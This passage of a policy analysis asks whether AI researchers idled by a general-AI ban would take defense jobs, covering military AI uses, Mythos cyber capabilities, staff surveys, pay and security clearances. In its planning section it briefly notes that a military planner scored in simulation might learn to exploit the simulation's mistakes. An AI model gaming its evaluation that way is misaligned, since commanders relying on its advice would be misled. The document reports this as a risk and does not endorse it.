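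Extra researchers would not produce extra aircraft, however, because the size of a drone fleet depends more on factories and budgets than on the number of people available to improve its software. Kratos, which makes a jet drone called the Valkyrie to accompany crewed fighters, has claimed that it could produce several hundred a year at $2–5 million each.

### Planning and command

Planning systems read incoming reports, summarize them and suggest what forces should do next. Language-model agents do similar work in civilian offices, so researchers could build an impressive one within weeks. Among existing systems, the 2025 survey by Simmons-Edler and colleagues lists Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT at the demonstration stage, and Shield AI's Hivemind, which also coordinates drone swarms, as deployed.

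A planner that deserves a commander's trust is much harder to make. A hacking attempt succeeds or fails within hours, but wars are rare, and nobody can rerun one to test another plan. Researchers could score plans in a simulated war, but the model might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. Only people with experience of real operations would notice many of those mistakes. Busy commanders may miss them too, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that commanders may defer to faulty advice.

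Labs have few people with that experience, though OpenAI has recruited some former senior US defense officials. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary until September 2026, joined the company two months later to advise on national security (Rogelberg 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined its board in 2024. The forecast concerns moves in the other direction, from labs to defense, but the more people like Driscoll and Nakasone a lab employs, the more defense work its researchers can do without changing employers.

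### Would a ban freeze the tools these experts use?

The strongest reason to doubt that idled researchers would add much is that defense programs increasingly rely on general models, which a ban would stop improving. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could repair important software before others had similar tools.

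The NSA wanted Anthropic's Mythos Preview badly enough to use it while its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with the company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), though parts of the agency later lost access to the next version, Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). By August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to a top official, and had a role in the government's new voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

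In recent years an agency like this could expect a better general model every few months without employing anyone to build it. A ban would end that, and the agency's new recruits would have to make up for the lost improvements with their own work. Some agencies might lose more capability from the ban than they gained from the recruits.

How much an agency would lose depends on how large those regular improvements are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's own *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "step-change" in this skill. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos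 Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organizations was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more only because they searched more. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a software library that other AI tools had already checked.

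### What could specialized training still improve?

A ban like MIRI's would still permit some further training of existing models, so military tools could still improve somewhat. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* gives the most optimistic view of what such training could do. The author suspects, without inside information, that Anthropic got most of the model's cyber gains by training it directly on hacking tasks. If so, the scarce inputs are practice environments and worked examples, which a defense program could make. The author predicts that developers could bring existing open models to a similar level within a year.

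Epoch AI's results somewhat support this. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much better. The snapshot and the April version were the same model, so the gap between them is probably due to further training rather than size. The comparison can't show whether that training was in hacking or in coding more generally.

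Evidence from small models is mixed. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which matched or beat frontier models on security benchmarks with only 4 to 20 billion parameters. AISLE sells security software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It emphasizes the task of matching known flaws to types of weakness, which helps defenders sort their work but is very different from carrying out an attack.

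AISLE also showed eight small open models the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, and most of them produced the same analysis. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models were given a lot of help, including being told which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Without these hints, a model would have to search far more code and work out for itself what was suspicious.

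Larger open models look more promising as a base for military work, and no supplier can withdraw them in a dispute. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump in capability to Mythos Preview.

Specialized training may still depend on general progress. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* attributes that initial success to general coding skill. The hardest operations might therefore stay out of reach until someone built a better general model, which the ban would forbid. A ban in late 2026 would at least leave programs with a stronger starting point than Mythos Preview, since Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security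 teams by October.

Cyber systems would probably keep improving under a ban, but more slowly. By a rough estimate, there is an 80% chance that the best systems would be clearly better two years into a ban than at its start. Much of that gain would probably come in the first year, as researchers built practice environments for tasks the labs had neglected.

A freeze in general AI would hurt drone work least. Drones' vision and flight models are already narrow, and better language models would do little to counter jamming or speed up testing. Surveillance would suffer more, because interpreting intercepted messages takes a general model, but existing ones already read text well and recognizing faces takes only a narrow model. Planning would suffer most, because it requires reasoning about almost anything that could happen in a war.

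Cyber work is the closest fit and the field where researchers could start soonest, but a ban would make it less valuable by holding back their tools. Researchers would take longest to become useful in drone work, though a ban would mostly not hold back the tools they need there.

### When weapons work becomes restricted research

The ban's limits on general research would narrow these jobs further. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher could lawfully use a known reinforcement-learning method to train a drone's vision model, within the compute limits. Inventing a method that learned from fewer attempts would be much riskier legally, even if the researcher wanted it only for the drone, because the same method might also help train a chatbot.

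Cyber work is especially hard to classify. If Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes from coding and reasoning, then training a model to hack may also improve its coding and reasoning, and a regulator could treat the project as an advance in general AI. An inference engineer who found a better way to fit a model onto a drone's chip might also break the draft's rules on inference algorithms.

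A cautious contractor would hire people to apply known methods, so engineers would find more lawful work in defense than researchers who invent new ones. A less cautious contractor might rely on secrecy, because classified programs publish little and an inspector who measures how much computing a site does can't easily tell whether a weapons team has also found a better training method.

If only one country imposed the ban, its government would both enforce it and benefit, as a customer, from violations. If the ban exempted military work, development of the tools would not stop.

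## Would researchers take defense jobs?

A ban would leave enough lawful defense work for the researchers it idled, but they could turn it down. Polls suggest that most American AI staff would do some kinds of military work, but perhaps fewer than half would work on a battlefield project. The best of these polls are five or six years old, and their respondents already had jobs. Low pay would probably deter more people from government posts than moral objections would.

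### What AI staff told pollsters

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked AI professionals whether they would work on Pentagon projects. They ran the survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched LinkedIn for people with skills such as machine learning at AI-heavy companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and only 160 replied.

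Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. CSET reports that only 7% felt extremely negative and that only a few refused absolutely.

The response rate was 4%, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Opponents of the military may have deleted the email, or they may have been especially keen to answer it. In a pilot, Aiken and colleagues removed all mention of defense from the invitation and found no discernible change in the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, but the pilot groups were small.

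The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for and said whether they would work on it. Some read about software to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, others about augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and the rest about office administration. Of the 21 people who read about disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about headsets for American combat operations.

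That gap is too wide to dismiss, but the 42% is only eight of 19 people. Even if those 19 were typical, a standard margin of error would put the share among all such professionals between 23% and 64%.

The headset was also a mild example, since the soldier wearing it still decides whom to shoot. The experiment didn't cover autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or offensive hacking, which many AI researchers object to far more strongly. It therefore can't show how many would refuse the work defense programs would most want from them.

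Asked what they would do if their employer bid for a battlefield contract, respondents most often said they would avoid working on it. Across all the contracts, very few considered resigning or protesting in public.

A larger survey followed in 2021. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of software engineers and other technical staff at large technology companies and defense contractors. CSET, which later compared the two surveys, reports that RAND received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 1.1%. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, and an overwhelming majority were comfortable with protective uses such as intercepting unmanned weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision.

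Nearly 90% of RAND's respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to the trade site Executive Gov. The site also reports that almost 20% of the engineers at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% in Silicon Valley. Frontier researchers are probably more like the Silicon Valley group, so RAND's combined figures may overstate their willingness. RAND also asked whether people were comfortable with a use of AI, as CSET points out, and someone who is comfortable with missile defense may still not want to work on it.

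Both surveys predate the general models that armed forces now use. In 2020 a Pentagon AI project was usually separate, narrow software, and a researcher who disliked it could work on something else. By 2026 an engineer who improves a chatbot may also be improving a military tool. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably made defense work more respectable in the technology industry, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably made some researchers more suspicious of such work.

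No one seems to have polled frontier researchers on the subject since that dispute began. A February 2026 poll of the general public, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The engineers' views in 2021 were not unusual on that point.

### What staff did about real contracts

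In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons. Maven continued with other contractors.

Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", terms of the kind Anthropic had refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked. The total later reached about 1,000, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. This time Google's management told staff it was proud to work with the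 military.

Employees had less power than in 2018. Layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace, and a former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where staff once organized. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms.

Staff at several companies had already taken sides in the Anthropic dispute. An open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had just over 200 signatures in late February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune's *Google OpenAI employees back Anthropic legal fight military use of AI* (2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 less than two weeks later, and that some employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's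 chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

These letters asked for limits on the surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight, so a signer could consistently take a job in missile defense or network security. An earlier letter by DeepMind staff went further and asked the company to drop its military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that it had 200 signatures in May 2024, or about 5% of the lab.

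Far fewer people resigned than signed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, left in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. *High-profile OpenAI departure Pentagon deal shows the storm is not blowing over* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Kalinowski as saying that AI "has an important role in national security", which again suggests an objection to particular uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google's deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes sending the lab's chief executive a proposal with stricter terms, which senior policy staff did not pursue. Turner resigned after Google signed the deal.

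René Mayrhofer, a security leader at Google, gave the Pentagon agreement as one of several reasons for leaving, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. By August, multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) lists the fight over defense contracts among DeepMind's troubles that year, along with late models and the loss of prominent researchers.

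Other people may have left without saying why, but most of the staff who objected seem to have stayed, as one would expect from the 2020 survey. Their staying does not show that they would accept a defense job. Someone who keeps working on Gemini while the Pentagon uses it has put up with management's decision, whereas someone who joins a weapons program has chosen the work. People who would never resign in protest might still decline to apply.

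### The physicists who refused missile-defense money

American physicists organized a much larger refusal in the 1980s. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Two years later, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. About 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed by mid-1986, including more than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Many of them thought the system could not work as promised and would speed up the arms race.

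The pledge doesn't seem to have slowed the program much. SDI's budget rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to about $3.5 billion in 1988. Universities received only a few percent of the money, and program officials still had more academic proposals than they could fund. Contractors and government laboratories did most of the work, and few of their staff supported the pledge.

Physicists probably hurt SDI more by criticizing it than by refusing its money. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could defend against missiles. Congress became less willing to fund SDI in the following years, though cost and the end of the Cold War were also major reasons.

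The pledge suggests that the share of leading researchers who refuse can be well above the 24% who felt negative in 2020, even during a contest with a nuclear-armed rival. But the signers had tenure or other funding, so many of them risked little by refusing. In AI, by contrast, a large share of the relevant experts work at a handful of companies, and a refusal by most of them would be harder to work around. But defense programs don't need most of these experts, and one as small as the Anthropic team at the NSA could recruit from a small willing minority.

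### What a ban would change

Unlike the people in these surveys, a researcher without a job would have to weigh defense work against unemployment or a less interesting civilian job. This should lead more researchers to accept, particularly among the neutral 39%, who had no strong reason to refuse.

Intellectual interest could matter almost as much as income. Respondents to the 2020 survey most often chose interesting problems as a personal benefit of Pentagon work, followed by access to unusual resources such as data and computers. Frontier labs offered both before a ban, but a researcher whose job afterwards was to make an old chatbot cheaper to run might find a classified hacking project more appealing. Publication limits and paperwork put respondents off, but a ban would already have restricted what researchers could publish about general methods.

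Frontier researchers also have more savings than most unemployed people. Many own shares in their companies, and those who have already sold some can afford to wait a year for work they like. A ban would cut the value of unsold shares, so researchers who had never sold any might be less choosy.

Some researchers would end up doing military work without applying for it. A lab with compute bills to pay would want new revenue, and the Pentagon is a large customer. The 2018 protests at Google worked partly because the company feared losing people who were hard to replace. After a ban, a lab would have more researchers than it needed, and anyone who quit could no longer join a rival to build the next frontier model. Management could therefore sign defense contracts with less fear that staff would quit. Employees could still ask to work on something else, as most of the reluctant respondents in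 2020 would have done, but there would be fewer other projects.

The politics behind the ban could push researchers in either direction. If safety campaigners had won the ban after years of warning about reckless AI development, researchers who agreed with them might be especially unwilling to build autonomous weapons. Others might resent the government for ending their work and refuse to help it. Some might see a defense program as the only place left where people took AI seriously.

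An appeal to national defense would mostly persuade people who were already sympathetic. In the 2020 survey, 40% of the respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Projects without combat uses appealed to more of the negative group, 45% of whom said such work would make them more willing.

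Appeals to national need would matter most if only one country banned general AI, because its president could tell idled researchers that the country was falling behind and needed them. That would probably recruit a good number of researchers who are neutral about defense work, but few who are firmly opposed to it. The appeal would be weaker under an international treaty, and a company pause of a few weeks would hardly change anyone's mind.

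### The pay cut

War Force, a 2026 Pentagon campaign to recruit software engineers, pays far less than a frontier lab. The starting salary is $125,776 for a post that lasts no more than two years (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*). Another Pentagon posting, OPM's *Mission Engineer*, offers a salary of $143,913 to $187,093 for a two-year term that may be extended to four.

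A researcher who earned $700,000 a year in salary and shares, the average assumed above to estimate Anthropic's headcount, would take a 73% pay cut at the top of the Mission Engineer range. Over two years, the researcher would give up a little over $1 million.

But the ban would have ended the $700,000 job, or at least reduced its pay, because labs pay that much to compete to build the next model. Suppose the best civilian offer after a ban is $350,000. The government post would then pay 47% less, or about $326,000 less over two years. That is still a large loss, but someone who wanted to serve might accept it.

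Contractors can pay more. Startups such as Anduril have advertised salaries of around $200,000 for senior software engineers, and shares can add substantially to that. The table assumes such a company would offer an experienced frontier researcher $400,000 in total.

| Defense job | Yearly pay | Compared with $700,000 | Compared with $350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Force engineer, starting salary | $125,776 | 82% less | 64% less |
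| Mission Engineer, top of the range | $187,093 | 73% less | 47% less |
| Defense startup (assumed offer) | $400,000 | 43% less | 14% more |

On these assumptions, a startup could outbid civilian employers after a ban, while the government's offers would fall far short. The result depends heavily on the $350,000 figure. If trading firms or large technology companies still paid $600,000 for the same skills, even the startup would have to rely on patriotism or interesting work to attract researchers.

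A government could hire frontier researchers without being bound by its own pay scale by contracting with their employer, much as the NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's engineers. If labs survived a ban with enough money to keep their staff, this would be the easiest way for researchers to move into defense work. Researchers who moved this way would be hard to count because they wouldn't change jobs.

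### How many posts there are

War Force is part of Tech Force, a program that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human-resources agency, launched in December 2025. Tech Force places early-career technology workers in government agencies for two years. Its goal for the first group was 1,000 people. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 had started work by mid-November.

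Tech Force hiring was slow at first. By May 2026, OPM had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started. The number at work reached about 60 in June, and the program then added around 90 a month across the whole government. At that pace, it would need nearly two years to take in the 2,100 people in the high estimate above, even if it hired no one else. A technology official at the Department of Energy complained that onboarding took too long, and another official said that the legal preference for veterans made hiring harder.

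The Pentagon's share is smaller. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* called for "hundreds of highly qualified applicants", so there may well be fewer posts than that. The engineers would install and adapt AI and other software inside military units, work that suits people who have built products on frontier models. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes the recruits as young. A senior researcher who had led a team at a lab would be overqualified for many of these posts and would have to leave after two years.

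Other openings require different expertise. The Mission Engineer posting lists "many vacancies" in Washington, but the work is mostly simulating missiles, aircraft and sensors in C++. It requires knowledge of a field such as hypersonic flight, radar or orbital mechanics. A frontier researcher would be useful on such a team but not qualified for the post.

The Pentagon has lost many more technical staff than these programs could replace. Terrill reports that its civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. The Pentagon lost more than 24,000 technical employees by the end of fiscal year 2025 and nearly 2,800 in the following quarter. These losses must have left a lot of work undone, but most of those who left had not worked on AI. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth also wanted fewer civilian positions, so not every departure left a vacancy. An idled researcher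 might also hesitate to join an employer whose civilian workforce had just shrunk by almost 11%.

The Army has found a way to recruit a few senior people without asking them to give up their civilian pay or careers. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, a part-time reserve unit for technology executives who keep their civilian jobs, and made its first four members lieutenant colonels. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. The Army could expand such a unit after a ban, but advising for a few weeks a year is very different from building a system. The unit's main effect on the flow of talent might be indirect, since respected colleagues in uniform could make defense work more acceptable to other researchers.

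Contractors and startups are less likely to run out of openings. They already employ tens of thousands of engineers, can open positions without waiting for a government hiring round, and have offices in places where AI researchers live. The number of contracts they can win limits their hiring. A government that wanted to absorb idled researchers quickly would therefore do better buying more software from contractors than expanding Tech Force.

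### How many would accept

If every researcher left without civilian work six months after a ban received a suitable offer from a defense program, a reasonable guess is that 10% to 35% would accept. The upper figure is a little below the 42% who said they would have worked on the headset project, because a survey answer isn't a commitment and some defense work is more objectionable than headsets. The upper figure also assumes that most offers come from contractors at competitive pay. The lower figure assumes that most offers come from the government and that researchers with savings prefer to wait.

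Applying these shares to the 100 to 2,100 people estimated earlier gives about 10 to 700 willing researchers, before citizenship rules and security clearances exclude anyone. The top of the range may be more plausible than it looks, because a collapse that put 2,100 people out of work would also make them less selective about jobs. The estimate does not include researchers whose labs took on military contracts.

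All of this evidence concerns American companies and, mostly, people in the United States. Chinese researchers might feel the appeal to national defense just as strongly and would probably have less freedom to refuse it, so the share in China could be well above 35%.

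## Could they get security clearances?

Much defense work depends on classified data. In the United States, even after being hired, a researcher would need a security clearance, which is the government's decision that a person may see such data. Contractors' employees wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. Many researchers at American labs couldn't get one at all because they are not citizens.

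### How a clearance works

People can apply for an American security clearance only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors them for a job that involves classified information. Intelligence agencies start the process only after making a conditional job offer.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, travel, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Errors cause delays. In the spring of 2026, investigators sent back 2.9% of submissions, and each rejection took 12.5 days on average to sort out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the federal government.

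Investigators next check records and interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does about 95% of this work for the federal government, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file and decides whether to grant a clearance. Automated checks for arrests, money trouble and other warning signs continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

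The table gives the latest average times for contractors' employees, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigators have finished. Hiring more investigators would therefore help less than hiring more adjudicators.

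Intelligence agencies take longer to clear people. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months for new hires, who may also have to take a polygraph and a psychological exam. An existing clearance may not shorten the wait. If the NSA hired researchers directly, this would slow the flow into cyber operations, where they could otherwise be useful soonest.

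DCSA had about 121,000 background investigations pending in the spring of 2026. That was less than half the 259,000 it had in mid-2024, but 20,000 more than in the previous quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the backlog for the same quarter at over 152,000. The larger figure may include the 27,000 cases from alerts about people who already had clearances, which would explain most of the difference.

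Idled researchers would lengthen this queue by less than 2%, even at the high worldwide estimate of 2,100 people given above. The government could also move a group that small to the front if it wanted to, but it doesn't always do so for technical staff. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to its head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

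### Who is shut out

An executive order from 1995 reserves ordinary clearances for US citizens. Green card holders don't qualify, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

The same order allows an exception called limited access, which lets an agency show a non-citizen with special expertise particular classified information for a particular project. The information can't be more sensitive than what the United States would share with that person's government, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British or Canadian researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not.

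Export controls shut some people out of unclassified work too. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, showing a foreign person technical data about a weapon counts as an export, even inside the United States, and the employer needs a license from the State Department. US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons, such as refugees and people with asylum, don't count as foreign persons. The department normally refuses licenses for Chinese nationals because of the US arms embargo on China, so a Chinese engineer on a work visa could work on a defense startup's payroll software but not on its missile guidance.

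The government can extend such limits quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a different set of export rules to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's general models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the rules' definition of a foreign national leaves out lawful residents, so green-card holders were probably exempt. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, so a nationality rule like those used in weapons work applied inside a frontier lab for 18 days.

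Citizens can also be denied a clearance. Adjudicators worry about close relatives abroad, especially in a rival country, because a foreign government could pressure them. Having parents in Shanghai doesn't automatically disqualify an American researcher, but it usually means more questions and a longer wait. Large foreign bank accounts, property or business interests raise similar concerns.

Current illegal drug use rules a person out. That includes marijuana, which Californians can buy legally under state law but federal law still controls. Past use is often forgivable if the applicant has stopped and admits it, but lying about it on the form is much harder to excuse.

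Some Chinese American researchers may not want to apply. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration had charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all of the charges (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*). Someone who remembered those cases would see more risk in listing every foreign friend and relative on a clearance questionnaire.

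### How many frontier researchers are foreign nationals?

No one seems to have published the citizenship of frontier-lab staff, so any estimate has to rely on where researchers studied. The most useful figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

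The country where someone earned a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, because some foreigners attend American colleges and many immigrants later become citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Six years is long enough for some to have become permanent residents or citizens, although Chinese and Indian applicants often wait many years for a green card.

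The sample also mixes universities with companies and predates the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT. More recent evidence suggests that the labs depend at least as much on immigrants. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that when Meta set up its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining, all of them immigrants and seven of them Chinese-born. Those 11 were star recruits, so they may not resemble the average employee. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) uses a newer edition of the same talent data and finds that the United States has become more dependent on Chinese researchers.

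In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals". They interviewed many people at the labs, but they were arguing for much tighter security against China. "A large fraction" could also mean anything from 15% to 50%.

A reasonable guess is that half of the frontier researchers in the United States are citizens, a quarter are permanent residents or protected persons, and a quarter hold temporary visas. This assumes that nine in ten of those with American undergraduate degrees are citizens and that the rest are split evenly among the three groups. The citizen share could easily be 35% or 65%. Perhaps 15% to 25% of all these researchers are Chinese nationals, including green-card holders.

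Researchers on temporary visas would also have the least time to find new work. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Layoffs from a ban could therefore force some of the people least able to do American defense work to leave the country before they had looked at many civilian jobs.

### What the employer needs

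A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, usually because the sponsor wants it for a classified contract. A startup may struggle to win that contract without already knowing the classified requirements.

Once a company has a sponsor, DCSA examines its structure, its honesty in business and its foreign owners, investors and lenders. The company's key managers must also get personal clearances. A startup founded by former lab researchers could have trouble getting cleared if much of its money came from abroad or if one of its founders was not a citizen. It might have to change who sits on its board or who controls its technology.

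Researchers would also need an approved place to do classified work. The most sensitive intelligence stays inside a SCIF, a room built and guarded to government standards, and on networks approved for classified information. A company without a SCIF can still get a facility clearance and send its people to a government site or another contractor's. The need for approved facilities could be a serious handicap for AI researchers, because a model trained on classified data needs approved chips as well as an approved room.

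Established contractors already have all of this, as do some technology companies that sell to the Pentagon. An idled researcher who joined one of them would wait only for a personal clearance, while a group that founded a new company would wait for both.

### Starting before the clearance arrives

The quickest way around the delay is to do unclassified work. Much of a drone's software is unclassified, though export controls often apply to it. A defense startup can have a newly hired citizen or permanent resident working on simulated flights or commercial imagery in the first week. Cleared colleagues may have to finish the work, as with the surveillance tools described earlier.

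Government employees can also start early. Agencies often make a preliminary decision from a few important checks, and about 80% of new workers start this way. In the spring of 2026, these decisions took about 24 days for jobs that need the deepest checks and 11 days for the next level down, though the figures cover only some agencies. A preliminary decision lets someone start work but doesn't by itself give them access to classified files.

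DCSA can grant an interim clearance within weeks or a few months if the questionnaire and the first record checks turn up nothing worrying. An interim Secret clearance gives access to most Secret material. Even an interim Top Secret clearance normally doesn't give access to the most closely held intelligence, such as intercepted communications. A researcher with a simple American background is a good candidate for an interim clearance, while one with relatives in China would probably have to wait for the full investigation.

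People with current clearances can move fastest. When someone transfers to an equal or lower position within the Pentagon, accepting the earlier clearance decision takes about two days. People with clearances presumably include the Anthropic engineers reportedly working at the NSA and the veterans and former intelligence staff at the labs. Cleared people are probably a small share of frontier researchers, but a program that needed only ten might find enough of them.

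A president could change the citizenship rule without Congress, because it rests on an executive order. The government has trusted foreigners in an emergency before. During World War II, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi worked on the atomic bomb for years before he became an American citizen in 1944. A president might relax the rule for Britons or Canadians if the United States were the only country to ban general AI and its leaders thought it was falling behind. Relaxing it for Chinese nationals seems very unlikely if China were the rival.

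### Have the reforms shortened the wait?

DCSA's average time to investigate the fastest 90% of Top Secret-level cases fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026. Earlier in 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) had already described investigations as the fastest in over a decade. Across the government, the whole process for the fastest 90% of Top Secret-level cases took about 148 days in early 2026, down from about 220 in the summer of 2025.

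Waits have improved less for contractors' employees, who would probably include most idled researchers. Their Top Secret cases now take 243 days, compared with 227 in an earlier report from ClearanceJobs (2026). But the older figure left out the slowest tenth of cases and the newer one includes them, so waits could have stayed flat or fallen slightly. ClearanceJobs describes contractors' waits as still rising.

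Past figures are also somewhat suspect. GAO checked data from seven agencies and found that 86% of the timeliness figures were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of the data agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so the recent improvement is probably real.

AI may have contributed, but how much is unclear. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, said that AI could cut parts of the vetting process "from months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Software gathers the evidence and makes small judgments for a human analyst to review. DCSA (2026) promises in its strategic plan that people will "own every trust decision". Decisions now take longer than investigations, so AI that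 only collects evidence won't remove the main bottleneck. It could help more if it let each adjudicator get through more files. Nehmer also expected about 43,000 requests a year as the Pentagon bought more from commercial firms, and those requests could use up some of the time saved.

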